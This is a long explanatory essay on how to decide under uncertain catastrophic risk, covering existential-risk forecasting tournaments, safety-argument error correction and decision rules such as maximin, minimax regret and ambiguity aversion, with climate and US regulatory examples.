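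The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant questions they paid people for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Reciprocal scoring gives quick feedback, but on how well people predict each other's answers. The participants who were best at this gave lower estimates of risk, and Hadshar points out that superforecasters did well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small group who talk to each other a lot.

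This table gives the median forecasts for 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and Hadshar. A catastrophe means more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, and extinction includes the population falling below 5,000.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
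| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI rows use forecasts from about 30 AI experts, who gave extinction from AI roughly eight times the probability that the superforecasters did. The two groups' forecasts were closest on nuclear war.

Four months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence impartially. They suggest that people looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely when they were less likely to be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI had extreme views about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. One participant blamed the format, in which people exchanged written comments and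 never talked.

The medians also depend on who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, as did about a fifth of the superforecasters. The table therefore reflects the views of people who stayed in one tournament in 2022, and experts recruited differently might have been less worried.

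The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. In a separate survey of 912 American college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5%. The institute then gave members of the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. An institute employee thought the wording had probably affected the experts and superforecasters less than the public, but the tournament had not tested whether or how much it affected them.

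### How the shorter-range forecasts turned out

By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

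People with better short-range forecasts were no more or less worried about existential risk, so the results don't help us choose between estimates of 1% and 6%. One reason is that someone with better estimates of rare events can still look less accurate. Suppose one person gives each of 38 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each of them 0.01%. Even if the first person is right, there is a 68% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the second person will look slightly more accurate.

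Both groups underestimated progress in AI. They forecast how well AI would do on three tests of knowledge, mathematics and reading, and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across the four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

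Forecasters have gone on underestimating AI since. In spring 2026 the institute asked a new panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which AI researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Alexander notes that as late as that summer, leading human and AI forecasters had put the chance of this happening in 2026 at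 5%.

A median cancels out mistakes that point in different directions, but not a mistake that nearly everyone makes. This is a reason to distrust a very low probability even when a large and careful group agrees on it. Still, faster progress does not directly mean a higher chance of disaster, and Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

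The tournament gives a rough idea of how much estimates of extinction risk should rise if AI progresses faster. Afterwards the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Both groups thought the speed of progress mattered, but even under the same assumption about it, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters', so they mostly disagreed about what very capable AI would do.

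### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Some estimates come from a calculation and look much firmer than a panel's guess. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had analysed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure like that cannot be the whole probability, because physicists make mistakes more often than that. Ord and colleagues write the correction as

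P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the analysis is sound. The analysis supplies only P(X | A). In the earlier example, where the calculated chance was one in a billion and the chances of a flaw, and of disaster given a flaw, were each one in a thousand, this becomes

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

Refining the physicists' calculation until it gave a risk of one in a trillion would lower the total by only 0.1%, whereas having another team check their work and halve the chance of a flaw would lower it by about half. Money for safety research is therefore better spent on independent checks than on refining the calculation.

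A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in the leading journals, and even that scrutiny would miss many flawed papers. They divide the possible errors into three kinds. A theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it. A model may leave something out, as when American weapons designers predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Or someone may make a mistake in the arithmetic.

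Long arguments are especially vulnerable to error. The safety case for an earlier American collider needed about 30 steps to show that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had just a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning after the collider had been running for five years. Their repaired argument put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

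A flawed argument for safety can have a true conclusion, which makes P(X | not A) the hardest of the numbers to supply. Estimating it means setting the argument aside and asking how dangerous the activity would seem without it. Ord and colleagues calculate how low it would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider to be acceptable. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the Earth's destruction would kill 6.5 billion people, the second term of the formula must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They consider it overconfident to assume this without further argument. Knowledge of possible mechanisms comes from the same physics that is in doubt, which weakens the reply that no known mechanism makes disaster anything like that likely.

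If an estimate of one in a billion is wrong, the true probability can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. Moderate estimates could as easily be too high as too low, so the correction barely matters for probabilities of several per cent. The argument for the correction could also be wrong, but even with a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are mistaken and the original one in a billion should stand, the overall figure is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original.

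### Finding the probability that would change the choice

The collider calculation starts from the decision and works back to the probability, and the government can do the same with its table. The expected losses were 4 + 100q for carrying on, 11 + 60q for partial limits and 30.5 + 15q for strict limits. Carrying on and partial limits are equally good when

4 + 100q = 11 + 60q, so 40q = 7 and q = 17.5%

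Partial and strict limits are equally good when

11 + 60q = 30.5 + 15q, so 45q = 19.5 and q ≈ 43.3%

Carrying on is therefore best if q is below 17.5%, partial limits are best from there up to about 43%, and strict limits are best above that. Officials who could never agree on a figure for q may well agree on which of these three ranges it falls in. If q were the chance of an AI catastrophe, the superforecasters' 2% and the AI experts' 12% would both lead to carrying on. (The losses are invented, so this says nothing about what to do about AI.)

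The same test shows whether a doubt about the analysis would change the choice. Suppose an official study puts q at 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that the study is unsound and a 30% chance of the extreme scenario if it is unsound. The corrected figure is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%, which is about 31 times the study's estimate but still leads to the same choice.

The two ministers' estimates, 1% and 20%, fall on either side of the break-even point of 17.5%. Instead of arguing about the exact value of q, they can look for evidence on whether it is above or below 17.5%. The closer q is to that point, the less a wrong choice adds to the expected loss. If q is 20%, carrying on has an expected loss of 24 and partial limits 23, so the wrong choice adds only 1. If q is 1%, the expected losses are 5 and 11.6, so the wrong choice adds 6.6.

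How an official combines expert opinions can also change which response the table favours. If six experts say 5% and four say 50%, the median is 5%, which favours carrying on, while the mean is 23%, which favours partial limits. An official who wants to minimise expected loss and trusts all ten equally should use the mean, because the median doesn't reflect how high the minority's estimates are. The tournament's organisers reported medians, which limit the influence of a few extreme answers but should not go straight into a table like this one.

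Break-even points depend on the list of options. Without partial limits, the choice between carrying on and strict limits would turn at about 31%. They depend even more on the losses. If carrying on would lose 1,000 in the extreme scenario instead of 100, the first line would drop from 17.5% to about 0.7%, and both ministers would choose partial limits. *Big Bang, Low Bar* takes its title from this relationship: the worse the possible outcome, the less probable it has to be to deserve action. (If the loss has no limit, the line falls to zero, which causes problems of its own.)

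Losses are therefore worth estimating carefully even when nobody can estimate q. The American government has required insurers for years to estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost them, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for severe AI risks.

### Whether a rational person needs a single number

Suppose an official has read everything the two ministers have read and concludes only that q is between 1% and 20%. Some philosophers think she can stop at that range, while others think she still needs to settle on a single probability.

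The argument for stopping there is that her beliefs should be no more definite than her evidence, a view James Joyce defended in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005). Scientific bodies often report ranges too. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls something "likely", it means a probability of 66% to 100%. Adam Elga argued against ranges in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), but he began with an example that seems to favour them. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems absurd to say that the probability of the next object being toothpaste is 54%.

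Elga then offered a pair of bets on an uncertain claim. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, so a person who knows both are coming and cares only about money should not turn both down. A person with a single probability for the claim would never turn both down, because she refuses the first bet only if she thinks the claim is at least 60% likely and the second only if she thinks it is at most 40% likely.

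Suppose someone's probability ranges from 10% to 80%. The first bet has an expected value of −$5 at 80%, and the second has an expected value of −$7.50 at 10%. If she is free to refuse any bet that has a negative expected value anywhere in her range, she may refuse both, even though taking both would guarantee her $5. Elga concluded that no plausible rule for acting on a range avoids this problem, and that rational people must therefore have sharp probabilities.

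An obvious reply is that she should plan ahead. Refusing both bets is a bad plan, so if she has refused the first she should take the second. Elga anticipated this reply and argued that, once she has refused the first bet, the second offers her exactly what it would offer someone who had never seen the first. If money is all that matters, it is odd that she must take the second bet when the other person need not. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele answered in *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014) that Elga's requirements on sequences of choices are too strong and that people who use probability ranges can still choose sensibly. Jake Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (2014), showed that at least one theory of probability ranges satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, and argued that Elga had given no reason to insist on the stronger one.

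These replies seem to show that a person who uses a range can still make sensible choices about money, but they do not show that she needs the range. Two people may both put a chance at 50%, one because she has tossed a coin a thousand times and the other because she has no idea. A defender of single numbers can say that the difference lies in how readily each would change her mind. On that view, the official can keep a single figure and add a note on how readily new evidence would change it.

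For the government, the dispute matters only if the range crosses a break-even point. If the official had said 1% to 15%, both sides would tell her to recommend carrying on. With 1% to 20%, Elga's side would press her to say how much weight she gives each part of the range. If she gives equal weight to the two ends and none to the middle, her probability is 10.5%, and carrying on again has the lower expected loss. If she replies that her evidence doesn't support any such weights, comparing expected losses cannot settle her choice between carrying on and partial limits, and she has to decide how cautious to be on some other ground.

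## Choosing a rule for the decision

Suppose another adviser persuades the official that q could be as high as 30%, so her range now runs from 1% to 30%. Carrying on is still best at the low end of the range and partial limits at the high end. Strict limits are not best anywhere in the range, because they overtake partial limits only at about 43%.

She could drop her range and treat the three scenarios as equally likely. The average losses would be 46.7 for carrying on, 33.3 for partial limits and 36.7 for strict limits, so she would choose partial limits. But if her staff split the extreme scenario into two versions with the same losses, the averages would become 60, 42.5 and 38.75, and she would choose strict limits. Her answer should not depend on how finely the scenarios are divided, which is one reason decision theorists have looked for other rules. Some of these rules use no probabilities,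 and others use a range of them.

### Maximin

To apply maximin, the government finds the worst loss of each option and chooses the option whose worst loss is smallest. If L(o, s) is the loss from option o in scenario s, it chooses the option with the lowest value of

max L(o, s), taken over all scenarios s

The worst losses are 100 for carrying on, 70 for partial limits and 45 for strict limits, so the government chooses strict limits. (Economists usually measure gains, in which case the rule maximises the minimum. That is where the name comes from.)

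The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule in the 1940s, drawing on the theory of games. It makes good sense against an opponent who gains whatever you lose. A government that protects airports from terrorists should expect them to look for the weakest airport. Floods and natural epidemics involve no such opponent, so the worst case is not more likely just because it is the worst.

Maximin requires very little information. The government needs no probabilities, and it only has to rank the worst outcomes, without saying how much worse one is than another. But it also has to ignore what it does know about the probabilities and the less bad outcomes. Even if q were one in a million, it would choose strict limits, with an expected loss of 30.5, over carrying on, with an expected loss of 4. It would also prefer an option that lost 44 in every scenario to strict limits, although that option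 is 14 worse in the mild scenario, 9 worse in the severe one and only 1 better in the extreme one. The economist John Harsanyi made the same objection in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He imagined a New Yorker with a dull, badly paid job who is offered a much better one in Chicago but would have to fly there. Since the plane might crash, maximin requires him to stay in New York.

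Defenders of the rule reply that it was never meant for such cases. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner adopted John Rawls's conditions for using it. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains above the level that maximin guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic. These conditions exclude Harsanyi's traveller, who has good statistics on plane crashes and cares a lot about the better job. They probably also exclude the government in the table, because it would like to avoid a needless loss of 30 if the hazard is mild.

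The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a similarly limited case for maximin in regulation, although he is a leading critic of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against serious threats before anyone has proved them. As Farber recounts, Sunstein set out several versions of a principle for catastrophes. The mildest only requires regulators to take account of very unlikely disasters. Under a stronger one, they pay for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance, and decide how large it should be partly by what it costs. Under the strongest, they try to eliminate the worst case. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein argued that following maximin would usually make people worse off, but that it can be sensible when the worst case is terrible and regulators cannot assign it a probability. He was more hesitant when eliminating the danger would be very expensive,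 or would mean giving up a chance of enormous benefits from the same technology.

Some of the situations he had in mind need no special rule. If a disaster is bad enough, comparing expected losses already favours preventing it, even at a low probability. The distinctive case is one where regulators have no idea of the probability, but the official in the example accepts that q is at most 30%. At every value up to that point, partial limits have a lower expected loss than strict ones, so if she used maximin, she would be choosing strict limits against all her evidence about q.

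### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, suggested in 1951 that people should look at regret instead of loss. The regret of an option in a scenario is how much worse it does there than the best available option would have done:

R(o, s) = L(o, s) − (the smallest loss any option has in s)

Under minimax regret, the government chooses the option whose greatest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a scenario is its loss minus the lowest loss of any option in that scenario. In the running table, the lowest losses are 0 in the mild scenario, 20 in the severe one and 45 in the extreme one.

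| Option | Mild | Severe | Extreme | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 20 | 55 | 55 |
| Partial limits | 10 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Strict limits | 30 | 15 | 0 | 30 |

Under minimax regret, the government therefore chooses partial limits. An advantage of this rule is that it counts unnecessary precautions as mistakes too. Strict limits waste 30 in the mild scenario, which is the reason for rejecting them under minimax regret but makes no difference under maximin. The rule also excludes unavoidable losses. In the extreme scenario, the loss is at least 45 whatever the government does, so only the part above 45 counts against an option.

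The great weakness of minimax regret is that the choice between two options can depend on which other options are considered. Suppose someone proposes a complete ban on the activity, which would lose 80 in the mild scenario, 80 in the severe one and 35 in the extreme one. The lowest loss in the extreme scenario is now 35 instead of 45, so every other option's regret there rises by 10. The greatest regrets become 65 for carrying on, 35 for partial limits, 30 for strict limits and 80 for the ban. Adding the ban makes the government switch from partial to strict limits, even though the rule ranks the ban last.

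Removing an option can have the same effect. If a court rules that carrying on is illegal, the lowest available loss in the mild scenario rises from 0 to 10. The greatest regret of strict limits falls to 20, while that of partial limits stays at 25, so the government again moves to strict limits. Its choice between partial and strict limits therefore depends on whether carrying on is allowed, even though it never intended to carry on.

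One can defend this up to a point. Regret measures missed opportunities, and with a ban available the government could have saved another 10 in the extreme scenario. If ministers expect an inquiry to ask afterwards why they did not do better, a longer list of options changes what they will have to answer for. But a citizen who cares about the harm itself has no reason to change her mind, since the losses from partial and strict limits are the same as before. The rule also lets a lobbyist who cannot win the argument for strict limits get them anyway by proposing a ban that will be rejected. A government that uses minimax regret should therefore repeat the calculation with unpopular options removed, and distrust the answer if it changes.

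### Weighing the best case against the worst

Maximin is the most pessimistic way of using the table. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951, in which the decision-maker chooses a weight a between 0 and 1 to express how pessimistic she is. She then scores each option by

a × (worst loss) + (1 − a) × (best loss)

and chooses the lowest score. With a = 1, this is maximin. With a = 0, she assumes that everything will go as well as it can. In the running table the scores are:

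- Carry on: 100a + 0 × (1 − a) = 100a
- Partial limits: 70a + 10 × (1 − a) = 10 + 60a
- Strict limits: 45a + 30 × (1 − a) = 30 + 15a

Carrying on is best if a is below 0.25, partial limits are best from there up to about 0.44, and strict limits are best above that.

The rule lets a government be cautious without considering only the worst case. However, it ignores everything between the two extremes, so the score for carrying on would be the same if it lost 99 instead of 40 in the severe scenario. The weight is also hard to choose. A weight of 0.5, which sounds neutral, selects strict limits, with scores of 50, 40 and 37.5. In effect it treats the extreme scenario as just as likely as the mild one, which none of the official's advisers believe.

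### Using a range of probabilities

The official does have some information about q, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave her a way to use it in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). She calculates each option's expected loss for every value of q in her range, notes the highest, and chooses the option for which this highest expected loss is smallest. As a formula, she minimises

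max E_q[L(o)], taken over all q in the range

where E_q[L(o)] is the expected loss of option o if the probability of the extreme scenario is q. ("Utility" is the economists' measure of how good an outcome is, so they speak of maximising the minimum.) The table shows the expected losses at four values of q.

| Option | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 17.5% | q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 5 | 9 | 21.5 | 34 |
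| Partial limits | 11.6 | 14 | 21.5 | 29 |
| Strict limits | 30.65 | 31.25 | 33.1 | 35 |

With a range of 1% to 30%, the worst expected losses are 34, 29 and 35, so she chooses partial limits. Unlike maximin, the rule leads her to an option that is best for at least one value of q she considers possible.

In this table, a higher q makes every option worse, so each option's expected loss is worst at the top of the range. Under the rule, she therefore acts as if she were sure that q is 30%. If the top of the range were 15% she would carry on, and if it were 50% she would choose strict limits. Her policy is therefore decided by whoever sets the top of the range, here the adviser who argued for 30%, even if he is known for alarming figures.

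She can soften the rule as Hurwicz softened maximin, by giving a weight α to the worst expected loss and 1 − α to the best, which economists call α-maxmin. With the range of 1% to 30%, she would carry on if α is below about 0.57 and choose partial limits if it is above. No value of α leads to strict limits. Weighting the best and worst equally led to strict limits when she applied it to the scenarios, but it leads to carrying on when she applies it to the expected losses. Anyone who uses such a weighting therefore has to specify whether it applies to scenarios or expected losses.

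A smoother approach comes from Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005). The decision-maker gives a weight to each possible value of q according to how likely she thinks it is to be the right one. She calculates the expected loss at each value, applies a function φ that exaggerates the larger losses, and then takes the weighted average:

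Σ μ(q) × φ(E_q[L(o)])

Here μ(q) is the weight she gives to each value, and φ expresses how much she dislikes not knowing which one is correct.

Suppose she thinks q is equally likely to be 5% or 30%. Carrying on has expected losses of 9 and 34, and partial limits have expected losses of 14 and 29. Both average 21.5, so a person who cares only about the average is indifferent between them. If φ squares each expected loss, the averages become

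- Carry on: (9² + 34²) / 2 = 618.5
- Partial limits: (14² + 29²) / 2 = 518.5
- Strict limits: (31.25² + 35²) / 2 ≈ 1,100.8

and partial limits win, because their expected loss depends less on which value of q is right. She would still choose them if they cost 2 more in every scenario. If she *knew* that q was 17.5%, the average of the two values, she would have no reason to pay anything extra. The difference is ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Higher powers make her more cautious, and with a very high power she would in practice judge each option by its worst expected loss, as Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed.

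The smooth model takes account of every value she thinks possible, so the highest value alone no longer determines the decision. However, she has to supply the weights, and the evidence did not support any. Farber thinks the model works best when people know all the candidate theories and how they behave, and are only unsure which is correct. People may be in that position when choosing between a few climate models, but hardly when assessing a technology that nobody has built.

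### Ellsberg's urns

All of this assumes that it can be rational to care whether a probability is known. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Daniel Ellsberg, 1961) describes a choice between two urns that has persuaded many people of this. One urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and the other holds red and blue balls in an unknown mix. You bet on a colour and win a prize if you draw it. Ellsberg asked people informally which urn they preferred, and many later researchers ran formal experiments. Most people prefer the urn with the known mix, whichever colour they bet on.

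No single probability can explain this. If you prefer the known urn when betting on red, you seem to think that fewer than half the balls in the unknown urn are red. More than half must then be blue, so you should prefer the unknown urn when betting on blue. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule does explain it. If the share of red balls could be anything from none to all, the lowest chance of winning with the unknown urn is zero for either colour, compared with 50% for the known urn.

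Howard Raiffa, a pioneer of decision analysis, replied in 1961 that a coin toss can remove the ambiguity. If you toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, you have a 50% chance of winning from the unknown urn whatever it contains. The argument is strong for urns, but it depends on being able to bet on either colour. A government has no such choice of bets on whether a virus will spread, so it cannot use a coin toss to cancel out its ignorance.

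Farber makes a different defence. A laboratory subject knows that the urn contains only red and blue balls and that the experimenter will pay. Outside the laboratory, if two models of a situation have completely different implications, we probably do not understand the situation, and both models may be wrong, as if the urn might also contain green balls. Farber finds it reasonable to dislike being in that position. But his argument is a reason to suspect that the list of scenarios is incomplete, and an official could respond by adding scenarios instead of changing her rule.

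In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made the more serious charge that ambiguity-averse people make plans they will not keep. For example, another of Ellsberg's urns holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Suppose a woman wins $100 if a ball drawn from it is yellow. If it is not yellow, she learns this and can then bet on red or black for the same prize.

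Before the draw, she compares two plans. If she plans to bet on black, she wins with black or yellow, so her chance is known to be 60 in 90. If she plans to bet on red, she wins with red or yellow, and her chance could be as low as 30 in 90. She judges each plan by its worst possible chance, so she chooses black. Then she learns that the ball is not yellow. The urn may contain no black balls, so black might now have no chance of winning, while red's chance is at least 30 in 90. She switches to red. Before the draw, she would have paid to stop herself from switching, or even to avoid being told about the ball. A rule that leads people to pay to avoid free information looks like a bad one for a government that hopes to learn as it goes.

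Marciano Siniscalchi answered in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2009) that she does value the information, but also values being able to commit in advance, and in this example the two conflict. If she foresees that she will switch, she can plan for it, just as someone who expects to overeat may keep no biscuits in the house. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff (2007) showed that she can instead revise her beliefs so that she keeps to the original plan. The drawback is that her bet on black then depends on the yellow balls, although she already knows that the ball is not yellow. Both approaches have drawbacks, but they show that she can anticipate or avoid the inconsistency.

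The official avoids this problem because every option in her table loses more in the extreme scenario than any option loses in the mild one, so a higher q is worse whichever option she chooses. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, she plans for 30% at the start and updates that same figure when she learns something. The problem arises when different options look worst under different theories, as when a government must choose between two new technologies that each have their own critics.

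### How the rule changed a carbon budget

A climate study shows how much the choice of rule can matter with real data. Drouet, Bosetti and Tavoni (2015), in *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report*, looked for the best carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world emits between 2010 and 2100. They took the cost of cutting emissions from 750 simulations, warming from 38 climate models, and economic damage from 20 published estimates. They fitted different models at each stage, including three curves for how damage rises with temperature, then compared budgets from 500 to 6,000 billion tonnes under three rules.

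Expected utility, the usual method, averaged over everything, with equal weight on each model. The second rule ranked budgets by their expected result under the most pessimistic combination of models. The researchers called this maxmin expected utility but noted that it differs from Gilboa and Schmeidler's version because it covers only uncertainty about which model is right. The third rule, maximin, used no probabilities and compared budgets by the lowest consumption per person under any model.

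Changing the rule moved the preferred carbon budget by between 500 and almost 2,000 billion tonnes, or between 0.25°C and 1°C of warming. That is as large as the effect of changing the weight given to future generations, which economists have argued about for decades. Expected utility never led to a budget that would keep warming to 2°C. Judging by the most pessimistic models gave much stricter budgets, mainly because of disagreement about the damage curve, and some of these would keep warming to 2°C.

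Maximin never led to a lenient carbon budget, but it did not lead to the strictest ones either. In the invented table, it always selects the toughest policy because strict limits have a fairly mild worst case there. A very strict carbon budget, however, has a bad worst case, since cutting emissions could be extremely expensive. A more pessimistic rule therefore does not always mean more regulation.

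The exact budgets are less reliable than the comparison between the rules. None of the 20 damage estimates covered warming above 4.8°C, and only five included a measure of uncertainty, so the three damage curves differ most where there is least evidence. Drouet and colleagues also noted that the estimates left out some kinds of damage. A follow-up using the same data, *A Simple Framework for Climate-Change Policy under Model Uncertainty* (Athanasoglou, Bosetti and Drouet, 2017), found that budgets of 2,000 to 3,000 billion tonnes, in line with a target of 3°C, were most likely to prevent large losses of consumption.

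Sometimes the rules agree, so there is no need to settle which is right. Van der Ploeg (2017) gave a simple example in which a government either taxes carbon or does not. If mainstream science is correct, the outcome is worth 17% of the world's 2015 GDP with the tax and nothing without it. If the sceptics are correct, it is worth 34% with the tax and 41% without. Maximin favours the tax because the worst result is 17% with it and zero without it. Minimax regret also favours the tax, because the most the government could lose by choosing wrongly is 7 percentage points if it taxes and 17 if it does not. Expected value favours the tax unless the chance that the sceptics are right is above about 71%, and Hurwicz's rule does so unless the government gives the worst case a weight below about 0.29. Van der Ploeg and Rezai, in *Climate policies under climate model uncertainty*, later worked out policies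 of this kind using the climate components of three well-known economic models and a sceptic's alternative.

Baldwin (2018) argues in *Choosing in the Dark* that when the rules disagree, economists should stop trying to identify a single best option. She thinks choosing a rule brings in a subjective judgement and presents the result as if it followed from the analysis. She would have analysts keep every option that is best under some plausible combination of beliefs and values. If everyone accepts the losses in the running table and a range of 1% to 30% for q, this eliminates strict limits and leaves carrying on and partial limits. Analysts can then report what each side would lose by giving way. A minister who puts q at 1% expects partial limits to lose 6.6 more than carrying on, while one who puts it at 30% expects carrying on to lose 5 more than partial limits. Analysts who follow this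 approach are honest about what the evidence can settle, but ministers still have to choose between two policies and might reasonably want a rule for doing so.

### What American officials are told to do

Farber wants to give officials a decision rule. He considers maximin too crude when precautions are very expensive, and prefers α-maxmin because it also counts the benefits that a government might give up. Suppose one model predicts $1 billion of harm from a decision and another predicts $10 billion, and nobody can say which is right. An official who gives the worse prediction a weight of 0.6 and the other a weight of 0.4 would treat the harm as 0.6 × $10 billion + 0.4 × $1 billion = $6.4 billion, and could compare that figure with those for the other options.

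Farber's case for α-maxmin is largely practical. An official has to decide only three things: the best outcome plausible enough to consider, the worst such outcome, and how pessimistic to be. Politicians and the public can understand these choices, and the arithmetic is easy to check. Experts using more technical methods may hide a value judgement in their models, but under this rule an elected or appointed official has to make it openly. Farber doesn't claim that α-maxmin is right for every problem, and describes the rules as a collection of tools. He also mentions a variant that adds the expected value of the better understood outcomes in the middle, which would meet the objection that Hurwicz's rule ignores them.

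However, his proposal is unclear about what to average. He averages expected harms in the example with two models, but his three questions are about the best and worst outcomes. In the running table, an official with equal weights would carry on if she averaged expected losses over her range, but choose strict limits if she averaged outcomes. She also has to judge probability to apply the word "plausible", since she must decide how unlikely an outcome has to be before she can ignore it. And an official who already knows which policy she wants can choose α to justify it. Publishing a single value for all agencies before they begin their calculations would make that harder.

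Farber addressed his proposal to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews major federal regulations. In Circular A-4, issued in 2003, the office gave agencies guidance on presenting scenarios and told them to consider doing more research before issuing a regulation if the uncertainty could change the conclusion. It did not tell them how to get from the scenarios to a decision.

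In Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), Farber suggested borrowing language from the federal guidelines on environmental impact statements, which many agencies and courts already know. Under his draft, agencies would have to consider even an unlikely catastrophe if credible science supported the possibility and it was not pure conjecture. They would consult the budget office about methods and at least describe the alternative scenarios.

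The office rewrote the circular soon afterwards. Its draft of April 2023 revised and expanded the guidance on uncertainty, among much else, according to Hay and Xie (2023). The final version followed in November. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, note that the final version told agencies to display important effects prominently even when they could not quantify them. It applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025.

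On 12 February 2025, after a change of president, the office withdrew the new circular and reinstated the 2003 text. The White House list of the office's memoranda up to late June 2026 shows no further change to Circular A-4, so American agencies appear to be working from the instructions that Farber called out of date in 2022. An official who faces a catastrophe of unknown probability can still use maximin, α-maxmin or any other rule, but the circular contains no instruction on which to choose.

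## When one extreme scenario outweighs everything else

A bad enough scenario can determine which option has the lowest expected loss, even when it is very unlikely. If carrying on would lose a million instead of 100 in the running table's extreme scenario, the break-even probability between carrying on and partial limits would fall from 17.5% to about 0.0007%, or 1 in 143,000. Nobody can estimate q that precisely, and the two milder scenarios would hardly affect the choice, even though the government understands them much better.

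A huge loss does not always have this effect. Suppose partial limits would reduce the million only to 999,970, the same saving of 30 as in the original table. The expected losses would be

- Carry on: 4 + 1,000,000q
- Partial limits: 11 + 999,960q

and the break-even probability is 17.5% again. An extreme scenario swamps the comparison only if the options differ greatly in that scenario, so an official needs to ask how much each option would change the outcome as well as how terrible it would be.

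In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the economist William Nordhaus (2010) describes a way to check whether extreme scenarios outweigh everything else. He imagines planners deciding how far buildings should stand from a geological fault. They first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then repeat the analysis with rarer and rarer ones. If the best distance stays near 100 metres, they can ignore the rarest earthquakes. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best distance, which Nordhaus calls strong tail dominance.

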